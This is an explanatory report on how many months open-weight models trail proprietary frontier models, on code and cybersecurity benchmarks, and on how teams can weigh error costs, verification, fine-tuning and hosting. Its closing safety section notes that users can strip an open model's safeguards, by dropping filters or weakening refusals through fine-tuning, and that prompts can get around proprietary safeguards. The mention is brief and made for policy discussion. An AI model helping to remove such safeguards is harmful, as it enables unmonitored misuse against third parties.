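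Open-weight models are probably further behind on code than the general index implies. A Claude model led the frontier in December 2026, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have mostly done better on software tests than their general scores would suggest. The gap on code would not be larger if the leading open-weight models had the same strength.

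Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. The software index uses a subset of the general index's tests, and Epoch AI rescales it to grow at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether programming has improved faster than other skills. It could still be used to calculate how many months open-weight models are behind in software, because that lag depends only on how the models rank and when they were released. That number would be more useful to programmers than the average lag on the general index.

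In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the score the best proprietary models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Many of the cybersecurity tests are highly technical. AISI's short tasks, for example, include finding flaws in software and working out how a program operates without its source code. Such tasks are very different from an ordinary question about a broken installation.

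In summer 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had models attack simulated networks, including a 32-step one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a model almost seven months older, while on the short tasks it was four months behind.

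The longer lag on long attacks may matter to programmers who want a model to work alone for hours. But AISI has only a few such networks, so it considers this weaker evidence. A model that stalls halfway may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may be bad at keeping a long plan going.

The British and Epoch AI figures may differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI measures the time between two models' releases. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it, so if Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months of its figure would be time since GLM-5.3's release.

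### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT. The largest Llama 2 model later scored 17 points below GPT-3.5 on InfiBench. If the first ChatGPT model was about as good as the GPT-3.5 version tested, Llama 2 was at least seven and a half months behind on technical questions, and GPT-4 was even further ahead.

GPT-4 was unusually hard to catch. The Decoder reports that it led Epoch AI's index for about a year, while later leaders have lasted a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, after about 14 months, although it scored 125 against GPT-4's 126. In November 2024, TIME reported an earlier Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4.

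Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B is consistent with the 16 months because the two are measured from different models. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but it was also about as good as GPT-4o, which was only ten weeks old. On Epoch AI's index, it was briefly level with the best proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

OpenAI's o1 models reopened the gap. In early 2025, Epoch AI reported that Phi-4, then the best open-weight model, trailed o1 by 20 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 29 points on hard mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 closed much of that gap within weeks.

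Researchers disagree about whether the gap has grown or shrunk since early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. But yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and that the leading open-weight models of early and mid-2026 were 2 to 3.5 months behind.

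DeepSeek-V3's estimated lag depends on the index used. The Intelligence Index puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old when DeepSeek-V3 was released. On Epoch AI's index, it scored above every proprietary model released before o1-mini and o1-preview, which puts its lag at 105 days. A trend line starting with DeepSeek-V3 could therefore show the lag shrinking sharply on the first index and hardly at all on the second.

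The lag clearly fell after the GPT-4 period, from more than a year to a few months, but there isn't good evidence that it has kept falling since early 2025. Most estimates for the best open-weight models in 2026 are between two and seven months. The higher estimates come from stricter rules, longer tasks and private tests.

A month of lag also spans more changes of the leading model than it used to. In early 2024, an open-weight model a year behind had yet to match GPT-4, which had led for most of that year. When the lead changes every seven weeks, a four-month lag spans two or three changes.

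### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to fit on a single top-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
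| Chatbot Arena votes | 12.4 months |

These lags are distances between two trend lines, one for small open models and one for the frontier, so they differ slightly from Raschka's measure. The first three rows overlap because the Intelligence Index included the other two tests. None of the four is a programming test. Epoch AI expects the lag on real work to be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

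The limit on model size came from a memory calculation. An RTX 5090 card has 29.8 gibibytes (GiB) of memory (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). At roughly four bits per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 GiB. The working data for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6 GiB, and the supporting software needs 2 GiB.

A model that reasons at length needs more memory for the conversation. At 20,000 tokens, the working data takes up about 15 gibibytes, which leaves space for a model of only about 25B parameters. Long reasoning on the same card may therefore require a smaller model, and the lag would probably be longer.

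Gemma 4 31B is within the 40B limit and came out only a month after GPT-5.4, which it beat on Gheyi and colleagues' refactoring bugs. That result covers one narrow task, so it doesn't show that the lag for models that run on home computers has fallen to a month.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Every lag measured from released models is a lower bound on how far open-weight models are behind the best model in existence, because counting unreleased models could make the date a score was first reached earlier but never later.

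An open-weight model's lag can be much longer when counted from the end of the proprietary model's training instead of from its release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, which increases DeepSeek-V2's lag behind it from about 14 months to about 21. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. On that assumption, Amazon Ergo's lag would increase from 175 days to 289.

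Makers of open-weight models also test and prepare their models before release. To compare how quickly the two sides can build a model, one would have to subtract both delays, and outsiders rarely know either. Cloutier and colleagues add that long delays at the proprietary laboratories are not new, so they don't think extra safety testing explains why open-weight models now catch up faster.

Some models are never released publicly, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI's general index can include only models with enough published results. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index but not on the general one. If that version counts towards the cybersecurity frontier, it may partly explain why the cybersecurity lag is longer than the general average.

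## Deciding whether an open-weight model is good enough

An open-weight model that trails the frontier by a few months may suit one team and fail another, because the teams ask different questions and lose different amounts when an answer is wrong. A team can find out with a test of its own:

1. Collect a few hundred questions from recent work, each with a test or a known answer that shows whether a reply is right.
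2. Set the highest acceptable error rate before looking at any results.
3. Run every candidate the way people will use it, with the same hardware, compression, hosting company, prompts and harness.
4. Record the full cost of each answer, including the time people spend checking it.
5. Choose the cheapest model that stays within the limit.
6. Keep the questions private, and rerun them whenever a model, a host or a price changes.

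Published rankings help with picking candidates but can't replace this test. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a weekend experiment in which five open-weight coding models, all running on one server, each had to build the same app, with user accounts and separate data for each user, from a single prompt. The results contradicted what the models' benchmark scores suggested. One prompt is too little to rank five models, but the result does show that a benchmark ranking can mislead someone choosing a model for a specific job.

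The error limit also determines how many questions the team needs. If a model answers all 150 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2% (a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of questions). A team that can tolerate only one error in a thousand would need about 3,000 questions without an error. Few teams will collect that many, so most will have to check the model's answers during use.

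### What a mistake costs

A wrong menu setting wastes a minute, but a wrong database command can delete a customer's records. *UtilityBench* (2026) accounts for this difference in its scoring. A model earns one point for a correct answer or an appropriate refusal, which includes asking for a missing detail or correcting a false assumption. It loses points for a wrong answer, and the size of the penalty depends on the question. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get very different scores.

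Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express the cost of errors in dollars. They also put a price on waiting and on refusals, but without those the formula is short:

*cost per question* = *C* + *λ* × *e*

Here *C* is the price of an answer, *e* is the error rate and *λ* is the cost of one mistake. Take two invented models whose answers people use unchecked. The open-weight model costs 1 cent per answer and is right 50% of the time, and the proprietary model costs 5 cents and is right 70% of the time. The proprietary model costs 4 cents more per answer and its error rate is 0.2 lower, so it is the better buy when *λ* is more than 4/0.2, or 20 cents.

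Estimating *λ* is the hard part. Zellinger and Thomson use medical diagnosis as an example. They assume a malpractice payout of $500,000 and, from published rates, about one lawsuit for every 1,500 diagnostic errors, which gives $333 per error. The estimate is rough, since they also quote about $1,000 for the same figure, and it leaves out the harm to the patient. A software team could do a similar calculation with the hours it lost to past bugs.

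Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than the model does. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. Adding a cost of $10 for each minute of waiting raised that threshold to $10. The advice is sensible when mistakes are expensive, but it depends on the most powerful model also being the most accurate on the task, which a team has to check for itself.

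### The cost of an accepted answer

Many users check an answer and ask again if it fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate what a correct answer costs in that situation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the user needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. Their formula has no separate term for checking, but it is easy to add one:

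*cost of an accepted answer* = (*model cost* + *checking cost*) / *p*

The table applies this to the same two invented models, once with a person whose time costs $2 per attempt and once with automatic tests that cost $0.001 per attempt.

| Invented figures | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 70% |
| Accepted answer, human check | $4.02 | $2.93 |
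| Accepted answer, automatic tests | 2.2 cents | 7.3 cents |

When a person checks each answer, the price of the model hardly matters. Even if the open-weight model were free, each accepted answer would still cost $4.00. To match the proprietary model's cost per accepted answer, it would have to succeed about 69% of the time. With automatic tests, failed attempts cost almost nothing, so the open-weight model is much cheaper per accepted answer. The two models break even when a check costs 9 cents, or about five seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, and few people can judge a technical answer that quickly.

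The formula assumes that retries are independent and that the check is reliable, and both assumptions often fail. A model with a 50% acceptance rate could have an even chance on every question, or it could always solve half of the questions and never solve the rest, in which case retrying is useless. Real models are somewhere between these two cases, as GPT-OSS-20B was on the refactoring cases. Erol and colleagues define their measure for each problem, and it becomes infinite when a model cannot solve the problem.

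A team can limit the cost of failed answers by trying the open-weight model once and sending the questions it fails to the proprietary model. With automatic tests, this costs 1.1 cents plus half of 7.3 cents, or about 4.7 cents per accepted answer. With the $2 human check, it costs $3.47, which is more than using the proprietary model from the start. Both figures are probably too low, because questions that one model fails tend to be harder for the other too.

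Zellinger and Thomson tested a similar arrangement in which the smaller model passed a question to the large model when it was unsure of its answer. The large model alone usually did better when a mistake cost 10 cents or more. The exception was the pair that started with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model alone for mistakes costing up to $10,000, although Llama did comparatively poorly by itself. How well such a pair works depends heavily on how reliably the first model's confidence signals its errors, so an open-weight model can be useful as a first stage even if it isn't the best at answering.

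### Checks that let errors through

Suppose that the automatic tests pass every correct answer but also pass one in ten wrong ones.

| Invented figures | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 55% | 73% |
| Cost of an accepted answer | 2.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 9.1% | 4.1% |

The open-weight model now looks even cheaper, but it gives about five more wrong answers per hundred accepted than the proprietary model does. It saves 5 cents per answer, so the saving disappears if an undetected bug costs more than about $1.

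Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem with real tests. They accepted any program that passed the original HumanEval tests, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set. A higher share of the weaker models' accepted programs turned out to be wrong. Some of these models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

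When the researchers assigned a penalty to each bug the tests missed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. If the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use a weak model at all. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an answer that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to have a bug the tests missed. The models are old, but the argument still applies wherever the tests are incomplete.

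### Fine-tuning

Users can train an open-weight model further on their own kind of question, as the InfiBench researchers did with cleaned Stack Overflow data.

| Model | Before | After | Gap to GPT-4 before | Gap to GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama Instruct 13B | 46.4% | 60.7% | 24.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Mixtral | 55.6% | 62.6% | 15.1 points | 8.0 points |

Fine-tuning closed more than half of Code Llama's gap and nearly half of Mixtral's. Li and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The training data came from the same website as the test, so the gain on other kinds of question may be smaller. Codestral scored 63.0% without this fine-tuning, so switching to a newer model would have helped slightly more than fine-tuning an old one. A team that fine-tunes also has to repeat the work whenever it changes models.

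Fine-tuning can take few resources. Kumar and Maarek (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, taught Code Llama 7B to explain mistakes in beginners' Java programs. They listed 85 common types of bug from earlier research and had DeepSeek-R1 write five faulty programs for each, with an explanation of the mistake and a hint for fixing it. They froze the model's original parameters and trained an add-on with 5.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's size. They tested each trained copy only on types of bug missing from its training data.

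A programming instructor, who was also one of the researchers, judged the fine-tuned model's feedback to be better than feedback from the same model with a carefully written prompt. Students rated the fine-tuned model's feedback about as effective as ChatGPT's, but only seven students took part, and they saw four programs. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the two models are equal.

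### Looking up documentation

Retrieval gives a model facts it hasn't memorised. A search program finds relevant passages in the documentation and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The team can update the documents without retraining the model, and with an open-weight model the whole system can run on the team's own machines.

Li and colleagues expected that a model with perfect retrieval from Stack Overflow would need only moderate adaptation to solve the InfiBench questions, but they left the experiment for later. The model must also be able to apply the right passage once it has it. In Zhong and Wang's Java test, an example of correct usage helped DeepSeek Coder but not Llama 2.

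The amount of text a model is given also matters. Mozilla's September 2026 report lists a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Someone using an open-weight model should therefore probably give it a few well-chosen pages instead of the whole manual. The quality of the search that picks those pages then matters more, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same search program and documents.

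### Asking more than once

A small model can often produce several answers in the time a large one takes to produce one. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) compares several attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with a single answer from the 32B version, using the same generation time for both. In Python, the small model won in every group of tasks. In C#, it won six comparisons, tied two and lost two, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

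Repeated sampling also requires a way to pick the best answer. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), a small model wrote several programs and one to three other small models chose among them. With this method, four of the five small code-writing models beat their larger versions. Both experiments compared small open-weight models with larger models from the same families, not with leading proprietary models. A user can also ask a proprietary model several times, so repeated sampling narrows the gap only if the open-weight model gains more from it or costs less to run.

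Checking all the attempts can take up most of the computing. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), open-weight models wrote both programs and tests over several rounds, and every program had to run on every set of tests, so ten rounds need 100 test runs and twenty need 400. In several settings accuracy was still rising after ten rounds, but by then choosing between the programs took more computing than writing them, even with 64 processor cores running the tests.

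Erol and colleagues found that two other common techniques, majority voting (asking several times and taking the most common answer) and having the model revise its own work, rarely justified their cost. Users also can't simply add together the gains from different methods. For example, the fine-tuned Code Llama's 60.7% is a best@10 score, so it already includes the benefit of ten attempts.

### Tasks where the gap is small

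On some tasks, an open-weight model comes close without any of this help. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 57 faulty Python programs written by beginners. Each model had to explain the bug and suggest a fix, and two expert programmers graded the replies.

| Share of replies | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
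|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation of the bug | 89% | 98% |
| No false or irrelevant bugs in the explanation | 28% | 44% |
| Correct fix | 88% | 93% |
| All six grading criteria met | 26% | 39% |

Koutcheme and colleagues describe the best open models as nearly on par with proprietary ones, which is fair for finding the bug (a gap of five programs) and fixing it (a gap of three), but too generous for the reply as a whole. Llama more often mentioned problems that didn't exist or didn't matter, which could mislead a beginner, though an experienced programmer would probably ignore them. The grading is also somewhat noisy, since the two experts agreed only moderately on the programs they both graded.

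A newer study of beginners' programs shows why one close result isn't enough. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program Fault Localization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 13 models ranked the lines of a program by how likely they were to contain the fault. On 503 C programs from a public collection, DeepSeek-R1 put the faulty line first 110 times and OpenAI's o3 99 times. The difference is within sampling error, and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 100, so this collection doesn't separate strong models from weak ones very well.

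OpenAI's o3 came first on the other two collections. The researchers took one of these from a programming site on a Beijing university's internal network to get a test free of leaked answers. DeepSeek-R1 therefore led only on the oldest public material, where contamination is hardest to rule out.

Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to open-weight models, at least against mid-priced rivals. *FindStatBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.1% in a run that cost $2.83, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best proprietary model in the test, scored 56.0% in a run that cost $22. The general version of Qwen3 also scored 6.5 points higher than a code-specialised version with twice as many parameters, so a coding model isn't necessarily the best choice for code.

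In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), models read a bug report and write a test that reproduces the bug. In the same harness, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to Claude Sonnet 5's success rate of 57.9%. It cost 1.75 cents per task, against 62 cents for Sonnet. That difference is large enough to matter even when people check the results. If each check cost $2, DeepSeek would need a success rate of only about 45% to match Sonnet's cost per accepted test.

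Proprietary models are not always expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost between 2 and 3 cents per task in the same study. Cost also depends on the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost 13.7 cents per task in one harness and 3.4 cents in another.

### Prices and hardware

According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading proprietary model on the Intelligence Index, at 60% of that model's price. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of Fable 5's price. The saving therefore depends on which proprietary model is being compared, and newer models of both kinds have come out since then. These prices are per token, so a cheaper model can cost more per answer if it writes several times as many tokens.

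Business Standard (2026) cites figures from the July edition of Mozilla's report, in which the cost of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in three years. Mozilla advocates open models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. But the fall in prices is large enough that the general trend would hold even if the figures were somewhat exaggerated.

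Competition between hosting companies helps keep open-weight prices low. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers Nagle and Yue, who argue that users of open models pay only for computing power, because any company can run the models. Even so, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. After such an increase, a customer can move to another host and keep using the same model, which is rarely possible with a proprietary model.

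Running the model in-house replaces the price per token with the cost of hardware and staff. Gheyi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on a Mac Mini with 64 gigabytes of memory. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on academic writing, reports that the larger GPT-OSS-120B runs on two data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. According to Mozilla, the best model for a single server was ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics card was 23 points below. A team that uses only its own small machine therefore faces a much larger gap than the headline three points.

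Hardware that sits idle for most of the day also makes each answer expensive, so a team gets the cheap answers people expect from an open model only if it asks many questions. Suppose a server costs $1,000 a month including upkeep. At 1,000 questions a month, each answer costs $1, and at 100,000 it costs 1 cent.

In a survey of about 1,400 developers for the same Mozilla report, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance and 23% complex deployment. Only 17% said that the models didn't perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to the tools rather than the models' ability, and the survey answers are consistent with that. A team should therefore also estimate the hours it would spend keeping a model running, which benchmarks don't measure.

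### Privacy, fixed versions and licences

Privacy requirements can limit the choice before anyone compares scores. If a contract or law forbids sending code to another company, the team has to choose among models it can run itself. Schools have a similar problem with pupils' records. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) notes that a small enough model can run on each student's own computer, so the data never leaves it. Such a model also works without an internet connection.

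These benefits come from running the model locally, not from its open weights. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company still sends that company every question. Koutcheme and colleagues used a hosting company in their experiments and acknowledge that this might defeat the purpose. Makers of proprietary models commonly offer security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and a promise not to keep customers' data. That is enough for many organisations, though they have to trust the promise.

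A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) gives this as one reason for testing only open models, since a model behind an API can change mid-study. A company that has tested a model thoroughly benefits too, because the model it uses remains the one it tested. But the model's training data doesn't cover later versions of a library, so its answers slowly go out of date unless the team adds retrieval or replaces the model.

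The licence is worth reading before testing. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) calls models "restricted-weight" if users must accept specific terms before downloading them, as with recent versions of Llama. Terms on a model's output can matter as much. Kumar and Maarek chose DeepSeek-R1 to write their training examples because its licence lets people train other models on its output.

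### What a short lag means for safety

A short lag also affects people who never use these models. A few months after a frontier model can do something, anyone with enough hardware may be able to do it with an open-weight model, without the maker's supervision.

Open weights give schools and small companies capable tools they could not otherwise afford. Researchers can examine a model's parameters, rerun the exact version somebody else tested, and look for faults its maker missed or chose not to disclose. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons people adopt open weights. The organisation campaigns for openness, but independent testers have indeed used official weights to expose badly run hosting services. Scrutiny is limited because most releases leave out the training data and few outsiders can run the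 largest models.

The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that offers a model only through an API can block a user, filter dangerous requests or withdraw a faulty version the same day. Once a company has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but the old copies keep working.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out a separate filter. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training of the kind Kumar and Maarek used to improve Java feedback can weaken them. People also find prompts that get around proprietary safeguards, but the maker can see the misuse and respond.

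Open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a new proprietary model can find security flaws, software companies can use it to repair their products before attackers have an equally capable open-weight model, whose use nobody monitors. Recent estimates put the lag at four to seven months for cybersecurity. A shorter lag leaves less time for repairs, but defenders without access to the best proprietary models get a good tool sooner. Releasing a model's weights is therefore riskiest when the model makes an attack quick and the repair is slow. Help with error messages and configuration files is nearly harmless, but a general-purpose model that provides it can often help with attacks too.

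Supporters of open weights reply that one more release adds little danger once several similar models are available. That argument is reasonable for a model that only matches existing ones, but it doesn't apply to the first open-weight model to reach a new level. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a short time, such models arrive more often or sooner after the frontier models.

Mozilla's September report says that Washington debated a ban over the summer and declined it, but policy remains unsettled. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman treats where to place guardrails and who gets a say in setting them as open questions. With an open-weight model, whoever deploys it must do much of that work. Downloading a model that is already public hardly changes what an attacker can obtain, but the team doing so takes on the filtering, monitoring and updates that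 a proprietary maker would otherwise provide, and should include them in the cost.
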